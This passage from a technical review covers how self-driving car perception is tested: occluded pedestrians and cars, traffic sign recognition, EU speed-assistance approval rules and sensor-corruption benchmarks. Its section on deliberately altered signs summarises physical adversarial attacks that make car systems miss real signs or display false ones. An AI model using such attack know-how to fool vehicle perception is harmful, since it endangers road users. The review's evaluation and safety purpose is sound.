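The best-scoring detectors may also be too slow for a car. F2DNet took 0.44 seconds per image and LSFM took 0.18 on the 2017 consumer graphics card that Khan and colleagues used. The braking calculation allows 0.4 seconds for all processing. Newer hardware would be faster, but a car's computer must also run other tasks.

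Detectors small enough to run easily in a car find fewer people. Wang and colleagues tested several, and most of the recent ones found only 50% to 54% of the pedestrians in CityPersons. These figures are recall at a single threshold, so they can't be compared with the LAMR scores. The tests shrink the images from 2,048 pixels wide to 640, which is probably part of the problem. This reduces a pedestrian 22 metres away from 190 pixels tall to about 59, and one who was 50 pixels tall to 16.

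### Which hidden parts matter most

Onyenweaku and colleagues report that a detector called YOLOv8x missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones on the KITTI dataset. The gap is too large to be chance, but the 27% is imprecise because at most 134 of the 709 pedestrians in the test images can have been largely occluded. The three trained copies of the detector were tested on the same pedestrians, so running all three adds little evidence about other pedestrians.

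*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on which parts of the body matter for detection. It ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Labels on the images record whether each of 17 points on the body, such as the left knee or right ear, is hidden. For each point, the study compared the miss rates when it was hidden and when it was visible. The table averages the results over the eight detectors, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

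| Difference between pedestrians | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Hips, knees or ankles hidden | 21.1 points |
| Shoulders, elbows or wrists hidden | 12.2 points |
| Eyes, ears or nose hidden | 4.7 points |
| Legs together instead of apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Arms straight instead of bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side instead of from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side instead of from the front | 3.0 points |

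Parked cars hide the part of the body that matters most to these detectors. People crossing the road usually appear from the side, and people waiting at the kerb often stand with their legs together, so the pedestrians a car most needs to detect are also among the harder ones to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people taller than 110 pixels, and every difference stayed in the same direction, so size does not explain the pattern.

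However, the figures don't prove that hiding a knee impairs recognition more than hiding a shoulder. A car that hides someone's knees also hides their ankles and perhaps their hips, so these people are probably less visible overall. But a nose is hidden whenever someone faces away, even when the rest of the body is visible. To isolate the effect of each part, testers would have to cover different parts of the same pedestrians while keeping the visibility ratio constant.

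Detectors also differ greatly in how well they cope with hidden body parts. Hiding the knees or ankles raised the miss rate of one version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, by about 33 percentage points. It raised the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, which its developers trained for pedestrians, by only 6 or 7. The comparison uses the same confidence threshold for both and doesn't count false positives, so some of the gap may come from Cascade R-CNN reporting more boxes of every kind. Even so, a company should measure its own detector, since the averages are a poor guide to any single one.

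### Pedestrians directly in front of the car

Feifel and colleagues object to the reasonable subset because it selects people by visibility and height in the image, without regard to danger. In one of their examples, a group crosses right in front of the car, and the subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in the car's path.

They propose sorting the pedestrians again, using labels that assign every pixel in the image to a particular person or type of object. If a pedestrian's own pixels fill less than 60% of the full box, that person may be partly hidden, and the other pixels in the box show what is in the way.

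| Category | Meaning | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall, so within about 22 metres | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible but smaller | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Behind an object such as a car, a sign or a hedge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Behind other pedestrians | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Behind both | 130 |

Nearly four in five of the clearly visible pedestrians are in the background, so a score that counts everyone equally mostly measures how well a detector finds distant people.

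The **filtered log-average miss rate** uses the LAMR formula but counts misses in only one category. A second version also restricts false positives to ghost detections. Feifel and colleagues trained four detector designs 11 times each and averaged the scores.

| Design | LAMR, reasonable subset | Filtered, background | Filtered, foreground | Filtered, foreground, counting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
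| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The standard score and the background score rank the designs in the same order, but the order changes for nearby pedestrians. FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last place to second, and in the final column its result is statistically indistinguishable from the leader's. MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last. A company that chose its detector by the standard score could therefore reject one that detects nearby pedestrians about as well as the leader.

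These results support the criticism, but they cover only four designs from 2022 or earlier, all trained with the standard score as the target. The comparison with other researchers' detectors also ends in 2022, with F2DNet. There are also only 348 nearby pedestrians, so missing one gives a measured miss rate of 0.29%. Even if a detector found all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.9% (the upper limit with 95% confidence).

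A more serious gap is that the foreground contains only clearly visible people. A child 10 metres ahead who is hidden to the chest by a parked car falls into the same category, environmental occlusion, as a person half hidden behind a hedge 80 metres away. Feifel and colleagues define a filtered score for this category too, but their comparison gives results only for the foreground and background. A requirement should set a separate limit for pedestrians who are both partly hidden and within braking distance. Fully hidden pedestrians need another remedy, such as driving more slowly past parked cars.

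### Partly hidden cars

KITTI's standard test for cars has three grades. The easy grade includes only fully visible cars at least 40 pixels tall. The moderate grade adds partly occluded cars and lowers the minimum height to 25 pixels, and the hard grade adds largely occluded ones. In KITTI's camera images, a car 1.5 metres tall is 25 pixels tall at about 43 metres. By the braking formula, a car travelling at 110 km/h on a dry road needs about 86 metres to stop. Even the hard grade therefore doesn't test recognition over the farther half of that distance.

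The matching rule also affects the results for occluded cars. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, compared with 0.5 for pedestrians. Suppose a van hides 40% of a stopped car and the detector draws its box around only the visible part. The IoU with the full box is 0.6, so the test records a miss and a false positive. If the car is straight ahead, the planner probably has enough information to brake. But if the hidden 40% is the side that sticks out into the lane, the self-driving vehicle may hit it while trying to drive past. Testers should therefore check the IoU and also whether the box covers the part of the car that blocks the lane.

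Zhu and colleagues tested only classification, and Kassaw and colleagues left out vehicles, so a carmaker can't use their comparisons of people with networks to estimate how often its detector would miss a half-hidden car in a street. The results for pedestrians don't apply to cars either, because cars are rigid and look very different from different sides.

The same obstacle can hide more of a car from one angle than from another. A car is about 1.8 metres wide from behind and 4.5 metres long from the side, so a skip 1.2 metres wide right next to it would hide two thirds of the rear view but only about a quarter of the side view. A test condition such as "car, half hidden" therefore needs to state the viewing angle and which part of the car is visible. Tests should also include angles that are rare in ordinary traffic, such as a car that has spun across the lane or is lying on its roof.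 Training images contain few cars in these positions, which tend to occur just when the lane is blocked.

To measure the effect of clutter, testers can place the same car at the same distance and angle against an empty road and then in front of a row of similar cars, keeping the same share of it visible. Any consistent difference in the miss rate then comes from the background. Euro NCAP's track trials add clutter in a similar way. Comparing miss rates requires many approaches. If a detector missed the car in 4 of 200 approaches against the empty road and in 12 of 200 against the parked cars, its miss rate would have tripled, but chance could still explain the difference.

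## Testing recognition of traffic signs

Traffic signs follow official designs, so two stop signs look far more alike than two pedestrians do. But there are hundreds of designs, and some differ only in a small detail, such as the first digit on 30 and 80 speed limit signs.

Misreading a sign can be worse than missing it. If a car travelling at 50 km/h misses a 30 km/h sign outside a school, it keeps its speed, but if it reads the sign as 80, it may speed up. Requirements for sign recognition should therefore limit both misses and misreadings, with the strictest limit on misreadings that raise the speed. Stop signs also need a strict limit on misses, because a car that misses one may drive into crossing traffic.

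### How far away the car must read a sign

Recognition usually takes two stages. A detector finds the sign in the full image, then a classifier identifies it from the cropped patch.

The table shows how far ahead the car must finish both stages. The distances are based on comfortable braking at 3 m/s² and the 0.4 seconds of processing from the braking formula. The pixel heights use the same camera scaling as for pedestrians, with a stop sign 75 centimetres tall and a speed limit sign 60 centimetres tall.

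| Task | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a stop sign | 38 m (49 pixels) | 140 m (13 pixels) |
| Slow to a new limit by the time the car reaches the sign | 26 m, for a limit of 30 (56 pixels) | 77 m, for a limit of 70 (19 pixels) |

The digits on a speed limit sign 19 pixels tall are less than ten pixels tall. Emergency braking on a dry road would cut the 140 metres to about 67, but a car that braked that hard at every stop sign would risk being hit from behind.

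### The German benchmark

For years, the standard test was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which tests only the second stage, classification. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It contains 51,840 cropped images of signs in 43 classes.

| | Correct, of 12,630 test images |
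|---|---|
| Group of neural networks that vote | 99.46% |
| Best person | 99.22% |
| Average person | 98.84% |
| Simple linear classifier | 95.68% |

The best network entry made about 68 errors and the best person about 99. The leaderboard kept by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which created the benchmark, lists a later network at 99.71% accuracy, or about 37 errors.

People and networks made different mistakes. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly small images with illegible digits. More than 15% of the networks' errors came from a single priority-road sign, which they misclassified in images where overexposure had bleached its yellow centre. People easily recognise this sign by its diamond shape.

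Stallkamp and colleagues say the networks' lead over the best person is statistically significant, but their calculation treats every image as independent. The benchmark has 30 images of each physical sign, so the test images show only about 421 signs, and one badly lit sign can cause many errors.

The selection of images also made the test easier than recognising signs on the road. The test excluded any sign with fewer than 30 images, which at 25 frames a second means any sign in view for less than 1.2 seconds. This would exclude many signs that a passing truck hides for most of the approach. The test also left out the rarest classes, had no images taken in the dark, and did not require finding signs in a street scene.

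### Larger collections of signs

Newer datasets include more countries and more kinds of sign. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into one dataset of about 1.27 million images, some of them artificially altered copies, in 454 classes. They compared 19 models, including ResNet50 (the older network from the experiments on human sight) and CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with text before they trained it on signs.

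| Share of cropped signs classified correctly | CLIP (best overall) | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 93.1% | 87.7% |
| Rare classes (fewer than 40 test images) | 92.9% | 83.8% |
| Datasets left out of training (average of ten) | 93.5% | 89.0% |

The best error rate is almost nine times that of the winning networks on the German benchmark. By the scaling above, a 60-centimetre sign spans 30 pixels at about 49 metres, so the small images correspond to the distances at which a fast car must recognise signs. CLIP's advantage is largest on rare signs, but it needs about ten times as much computation per image as ResNet50.

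For nine of the ten datasets in the last row, Zhao and colleagues also removed all other training images from the same region. ResNet50 then classified only 84.6% of Polish signs correctly, compared with 97.2% for CLIP. A company that takes a car into a new country should therefore test it there first, even though many sign designs look familiar.

### Darkness, weather and damage

All these results apply only once a sign has been detected. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested both detection and classification on the kind of small computer that fits in a vehicle. On unlit rural roads, the detector's mAP@50 was only 56.6%, but the classifier still did well on the signs that were detected. *SafeStudent Driving* (2026) reports the opposite problem at night. Its detector often found the sign, but the software that reads the number failed more often because of headlight glare, reflective sign material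 and blur. Both tests used too few recordings to show which stage is generally weaker at night.

Another system appears to do better in bad weather than in good. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses data from more than 60 countries, reports that the system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. A likely explanation is that people drive more slowly in snow, which gives the tracker more frames of each sign. At ten frames a second, a car that first detects a sign 50 metres away captures 36 frames of it at 50 km/h but only 18 at 100 km/h. The paper cites lower speeds and the way signs reflect headlights as reasons why its system works well at night. To isolate the effect of snow, testers would have to compare cars approaching the same signs at the same speed in snow and in clear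 weather.

Falling snow is a different problem from snow stuck to a sign. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), which is about road maintenance, lists kinds of damage and obstruction that a test could include, such as fading, dents, warping, water drops, branches and poles. Real examples are scarce, and 300 of the paper's 706 training pictures of damaged signs were artificial.

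Partly covering a sign can greatly reduce recognition accuracy. In *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), a detector trained on fully visible signs recognised 95% of such signs but only 64% of partly hidden ones. Training on pictures with squares and stripes pasted over the signs gave an accuracy as low as 55% on signs with real obstructions. A network trained on photographs of real obstructions reached 96%. These results are a reason for caution about tests that simulate cover, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which hides 30 British signs behind a growing rectangle at seven levels of visibility.

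As with cars, the visible share of a sign is a poor measure of how hard the sign is to recognise. A branch can hide half of a stop sign and leave its shape and colour recognisable, while a little snow on the left side of an 8 can make it look like a 3. A test should therefore specify which part of the sign is hidden.

Even undamaged signs can be hard to recognise in ordinary street scenes. *SignRAG* (2025) presents a system that looks signs up in a reference database instead of training on each one. The system identified about 82% of 181 signs photographed from a vehicle, about 13 percentage points lower than its rate on ideal images.

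### Deliberately altered signs

People can also alter a sign so that it still looks normal to a driver but misleads the software. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a well-known 2018 method that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial system in a real car.

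Many experiments still use conditions far from those on the road. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres, an A4 sheet looks as wide as a 60-centimetre sign about 4 metres away, and at that distance a car has almost passed the sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well three published methods for hiding traffic signs work on four production cars. They tried two versions of each method on stop signs and speed limit signs. Of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

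Each combination had only three runs, all in sunshine and at 8 km/h. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, so the result for any one combination is weak evidence. The 84 failures across all 28 combinations are much stronger evidence that laboratory success rates don't carry over to these cars.

Wang and colleagues think that one reason may be the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but to create a false sign it has to work only once. If it works with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

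P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, these are about 0.1% and 99.9%. The real gap is smaller because successive images are similar, but later results fit the pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two production cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning in 97% of runs.

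Memory has the same effect on ordinary mistakes. Suppose a car misreads a sign in 0.5% of frames, with errors independent between frames, and stores any reading that appears once. Over 36 frames, it would store a wrong reading for about one sign in six. As with phantom obstacles, requiring several frames to agree would remove most of these errors, but the car would miss some signs that it sees only briefly.

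### The EU's rules for speed assistance

The EU has a legal requirement for reading signs in its rules for intelligent speed assistance, a driver-assistance function that warns drivers when they exceed the limit or holds the car's speed down. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains these rules, which have applied since July 2022.

The system must recognise every sign that shows a numerical speed limit for that type of vehicle. It must also determine the limits set by the other signs in a catalogue for each country, such as the struck-through number that marks the end of a limit. It must do this no later than 2 seconds after the car passes the sign, when a car travelling at 100 km/h is 56 metres beyond it. This is acceptable for a warning to a driver, but an automated car would need to read the sign 77 metres before reaching it to slow to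 70 km/h in time.

The rules cover day and night but leave out most of the difficult conditions. The sign must have no significant damage, such as fading or bending, and no leaves, snow or dirt may cover any part of it. The car must have a clear view for at least 1 second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow.

Approval involves three tests:

- **Signs with numbers.** The testing body sets up at least three different signs that are missing from the car's map. The car must get all of them right. A system that reads 80% of signs would still pass a test with three signs about half the time.
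- **Signs without a current number.** The car must respond correctly to at least three of these, and it may use its map.
- **A road drive.** The car drives 400 km on a mixture of urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways, with at least 15% of the distance in darkness. It must have the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road.

In the first two tests, the testers must avoid having more than one sign in view at a time, which removes most of the clutter. The road drive is more realistic, but its score depends on distance:

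score = distance with the correct limit / total distance

If the route includes 40 stretches of 1 km with a temporary or local limit, spread evenly over the three types of road, a car could get the limit wrong on every one of them and still pass with 90%.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found a similar gap on real roads. It tested three cars and scored them both by distance and at each change of speed limit, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The worst, an MG ZS, was correct for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best scored 98% by distance and 90% by changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that such errors are why people switch the function off. Three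 cars are too few to judge the whole market, but the MG's results show that a system can pass on distance and still be wrong at about a quarter of the changes.

### Maps, memory and roadworks

A map can supply a speed limit when the camera misses the sign. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) proposed this for a system that detected about 90% of speed limit signs. The map would help when another vehicle hid a sign, and the camera would detect temporary limits missing from the map.

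If the camera misses 10% of signs, the map is wrong for 5%, and their errors are independent, both fail at only 0.5% of signs. At new roadworks, however, the map is probably wrong about every temporary limit, so the car depends entirely on its camera. The EU requires carmakers to provide map updates at least once a year, but roadworks may last only three weeks.

Signs at roadworks can also be difficult for a camera to recognise. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system on 39 speed limit signs at American roadworks. The system recognised 21 (54%) and missed others in conditions such as night-time rain and heavy fog. It never reported the wrong speed and made only one false detection, because its developers had prioritised reliable readings over finding every sign. Because signs were repeated, the system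 recognised a limit by the second sign in nine of ten recordings.

At roadworks, a company cannot rely on the map to fill the gaps left by the cautious setting, because the map would supply the old limit. A car that missed a temporary 50 sign would then drive through at 100, and its software would detect no conflict between camera and map. If the car has detected cones or workers but no speed limit, it should slow down and treat the limit as unknown.

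The speed limit held in the car's memory can also be out of date. If the car misses the sign at the end of roadworks, it may continue at 50 while the traffic behind it speeds up to 100. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) warns about signs that apply only to an exit lane. A car staying on the motorway could read such a sign correctly and still adopt the wrong limit.

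The EU's first test uses signs that aren't in the car's map, so a correct map can't make up for a poor camera. Testers should also repeat each approach with an outdated map that contains the wrong speed limit, since the car's map will usually be outdated at roadworks.

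## Running a benchmark of image and sensor corruptions

Researchers often simulate fog to test a detector, because it is hard to film the same street with the same pedestrians in both foggy and clear air. They add the fog by computer to images that people have already labelled, then measure how much worse the detector gets. Nothing else in the scene changes, so any difference in the score comes from the simulated fog.

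The method has four steps:

1. Take a clean test set that the detector never trained on, and record the detector's score.
2. Apply each corruption to every image or lidar scan at several severities. The labels usually stay valid because the objects stay where they were.
3. Run the detector on all the degraded versions without retraining or adjusting it.
4. Combine the results into a few summary scores.

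Combining the results causes the most trouble, because two common formulas can rank the same detectors in opposite orders.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for later benchmarks with ImageNet-C, a degraded copy of ImageNet's validation photographs for testing classifiers. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 versions of every photograph.

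Some corruptions cause far more errors than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates for one corruption at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%. People could easily read this as the share of images it gets wrong, but it means that ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

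A variant called relative mCE subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it counts only the errors that the corruption adds. By this measure, classifiers barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet. ResNet did better on corrupted images mainly because it was better at recognising clean ones.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no occlusion. A classifier could therefore rank first on the benchmark and still fail to recognise a half-hidden car.

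### The share of the clean score that a detector keeps

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three collections of images for testing detectors, including the Cityscapes street scenes. They use two formulas:

mPC = average of P over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities

rPC = mPC / P on clean images

where P is the detector's average precision. The first, mean performance under corruption, is the score on degraded images. The second, relative performance under corruption, is the share of the clean score that the detector keeps.

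Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, a third of its clean score. On PASCAL VOC, which has simpler images, it kept 60% of its clean score. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. On a road, small objects are often distant ones that a fast car needs to detect early.

The detector that keeps the largest share of its score on corrupted images is not always the best choice. If a company runs two detectors on 1,000 pedestrians and both produce the same number of false positives, the one that keeps the larger share of its score can still miss more pedestrians.

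| | Found in clear images | Found in fog | Share kept | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 950 | 760 | 80% | 240 |
| Detector B | 800 | 720 | 90% | 280 |

Detector B loses less in fog but still misses 40 more pedestrians there, and 150 more in clear images.

This happened when Michaelis and colleagues trained one copy of Faster R-CNN on ordinary photographs from COCO, a general image collection, and another on versions of them repainted in the styles of random paintings. On degraded images, the copy trained on repainted pictures kept 65.6% of its clean score, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary copy. But its clean score was so much lower (21.5 against 36.3) that it still scored lower on degraded images (14.1 against 18.2).

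The share of its clean score that a detector keeps can also rise even if corruption lowers the score by as many points as before. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a more powerful network for processing images, corruption still lowered its score by about 18 points, but the share it kept rose from 50% to 57% because its clean score was higher. Testers should therefore publish the clean and degraded scores themselves, from which anyone can calculate the share.

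### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C

ImageNet-C's corruptions affect only camera images, and some, such as a view through frosted glass, are rare on the road. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, each at five severities.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
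| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | 10 | Missing lidar points, interference from another lidar, camera noise |
| Motion | 3 | Motion blur, errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own movement |
| Object | 8 | Lidar points missing from one object, a stretched or rotated object |
| Alignment | 2 | Camera and lidar out of line, or one sensor's data arriving late |

They applied these corruptions to three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI lacks the data needed for some of them, so KITTI-C includes only 24. They ran 11 detectors on KITTI-C, 10 on nuScenes-C and 3 on Waymo-C. The table shows the mAP of three detectors on nuScenes-C.

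| | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Fast-moving object | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
| Lidar with a narrowed field of view | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Errors in correcting for the car's movement | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Average over all corruptions that apply | 22.8 | 49.8 | 61.0 |

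Dong and colleagues warn that the averages are not directly comparable between types of detector, because each type faces different corruptions. BEVFormer's average covers 12 corruptions, CenterPoint's covers 21 and BEVFusion's covers all 27. On the eight corruptions that affect all three detectors, BEVFormer averages 25, CenterPoint 51 and BEVFusion 61, which is the same order as their overall averages.

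The KITTI-C results show that adding a camera can make a detector worse. On cars in clean data, Focals Conv, which uses a camera and lidar, scored 85.9, slightly higher than the 84.4 scored by PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar. In simulated fog, Focals Conv fell to 44.6, while PV-RCNN still scored 79.5. The fog degraded both the camera and lidar data, and Focals Conv apparently relied too much on its camera images.

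Those figures cover only cars, which is a serious limitation. PV-RCNN's score for pedestrians fell from 54.5 to 0.7 in fog, so a company that looked only at cars would think this detector handled fog well. Snow lowered PV-RCNN's score by 32 points for cars but by less than 2 for pedestrians. Real weather seems unlikely to produce such a reversal, so part of it may come from the simulations. Researchers still use the car score to summarise robustness, as in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

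Scores on nuScenes-C have improved only a little since 2023. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average mAP of 63.1 under corruption for a detector that uses both sensors, 6.7 points below its clean score. BEVFusion averaged 61.0, 7.4 points below its clean score.

### RoboBEV

In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) test models that combine images from several cameras into one view from above. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, applies eight corruptions to nuScenes images at three severities. Six are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and reduced colour detail. The other two simulate camera failure and missing frames. At the highest severity, the camera-failure corruption disables five of the car's six cameras.

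The benchmark covers 30 models that use only cameras and three that also use lidar. For detectors, the main score is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation and speed of the objects it finds.

On clean images, Sparse4D scored 0.54 and the older DETR3D scored 0.42. But Sparse4D kept only 55% of its score under corruption, compared with 71% for DETR3D. Multiplying each clean score by the share kept gives 0.30 for both, so Sparse4D had no advantage on corrupted images.

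The averages also hide large differences between conditions. The smaller version of the BEVerse model kept 49% of its score on average, but 68% when cameras failed and only 13% in the dark. The average would therefore be of little use to a company planning to drive at night.

Xie and colleagues also removed one sensor's data from detectors trained on both cameras and lidar. Without cameras, BEVFusion's NDS fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. No detector could work without any lidar points, so to test lidar loss they kept only the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car. BEVFusion's mAP still fell from 0.69 to 0.08. A version trained on cameras alone scored 0.36, so a detector that has learned to rely on lidar may be a poor backup when the lidar fails.

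This test also shows that NDS can understate a loss of robustness. Without most of its lidar data, BEVFusion kept 47% of its NDS but only 12% of its mAP. NDS depends partly on how accurately the detector measures the objects it still finds, so the share of NDS kept can look acceptable even when the detector has lost most of the objects.

### Faults in several sensors at once

Bad weather often degrades several sensors at once. *MSC-Bench*, by Hao, Liu and colleagues, tests six camera-lidar detectors on ten single corruptions and six pairs, each combining a camera fault with a lidar fault.

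One detector, CMT, kept 72% of its NDS when cameras failed, 74% when many lidar returns were missing, and 59% with both faults. That is slightly more than the 53% expected from multiplying the two single-fault figures. This is only limited reassurance, because the software applied each fault separately, while on the road one fault can make another worse.

The most accurate detector on clean data is not necessarily the best choice. Is-Fusion had the highest clean NDS, at 74.0 to CMT's 72.9, but it kept an average of 62% of its score under corruption, compared with CMT's 67%. This works out to an average NDS under corruption of about 46 for Is-Fusion and 49 for CMT.

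The results for BEVFusion may be unreliable. Its scores with a lidar fault are almost the same whether or not its cameras have also failed, although losing cameras alone cut its score by more than a third. This looks like an error in the test or the table. An error would also affect comparisons between the other detectors, because Hao and colleagues use BEVFusion as the baseline for their relative scores.

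*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies snow, fog and motion blur to both the camera and the lidar at the same severity level. This is closer to real weather than corrupting one sensor at a time. However, "heavy" snow in the camera simulation may not represent the same snowfall as "heavy" snow in the lidar simulation, so testers should check that the two match.

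Researchers have also extended these tests to vehicles that share sensor data with one another, using 14 simulated camera corruptions and ten detection models. Sharing can help when one car's view is poor, but the shared data may arrive late.

### Blocked sensors in Occluded nuScenes

Something can also block the sensor itself. Occluded nuScenes (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025, in *Descriptor*) simulates this for cameras, radar and lidar. In this dataset, "occlusion" means mud on a lens or a gap in a sensor's data, not a van or hedge hiding a pedestrian.

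| Sensor | What Kumar and colleagues simulate |
|---|---|
| Cameras | Dirt, water, scratches and a thin haze on the lens |
| Radar | One of five radars failing, up to 99% of points missing, or position errors of 0.1 to 2 metres |
| Lidar | All points missing on one side of the car or within a chosen angle, or up to 99% missing at random |

All three models tested did worse on the degraded data. BEVFusion's mAP for detecting objects fell from 56.6 to 48.6, a drop of 14%. SimpleBEV, which marks the areas that vehicles occupy, lost 28% of its score, and BEVCar, which maps features of the road, lost 15%. The models did different tasks, so these figures don't show which is the most robust. The table of results gives only one degraded score for each model, without separating light dirt from heavy dirt or one fault from another. It shows that blocked sensors matter, but an engineer could not use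 it to decide how much mud on the lens should make a car stop.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations only approximate real faults. For example, they simulate fog or heavy rain in lidar by removing points uniformly at random, but real fog weakens returns from distant objects more than those from nearby ones. If a distant pedestrian reflects only ten points, removing 30% at random would leave about seven, whereas real fog might remove them all.

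### Choosing corruptions and severities

The choice of corruptions can decide which detector ranks highest. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are kinds of noise and none is glare, so a detector gets credit three times for handling noise well and no credit for handling glare. A company should choose its corruptions from its operational design domain. It can still reuse existing software, since Dong and colleagues' tools work on other datasets and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a similar tool for nuScenes.

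Setting the severity is harder. Michaelis and colleagues found no simple relationship between how much a corruption changes the pixels and how much damage it does. Fog and brightness change the whole image but preserve most local detail, while one kind of noise does great damage by altering only a few pixels.

The software's severity setting can be just as misleading. Kumar and colleagues used opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for both dirt and water on the lens, then measured how far each reduced the structural similarity between the clean and degraded images, where 1 means identical.

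| Opacity | Loss of similarity with dirt | Loss of similarity with water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

By this measure, the lightest dirt did almost as much damage as the heaviest water, and doubling the water's opacity from 0.1 to 0.2 made hardly any difference.

Corruption levels are more useful in physical units. Hao and colleagues set their fog levels at approximate visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres, which an engineer can compare with the 45 metres that a car at 50 km/h needs to stop on a slippery road. RoboBEV's darkness levels are scale factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which don't correspond to any particular light level in lux. Where no physical scale exists, engineers can use the human-tolerated range to set a limit.

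Averaging over severities can also hide a sudden failure. In Hao and colleagues' tests, detectors deteriorated little at the first two fog levels but sharply at the third, where visibility was 50 metres. The average over the three levels understates detector performance for a car that stops driving when visibility falls below 150 metres, and overstates it for one that continues at 50.

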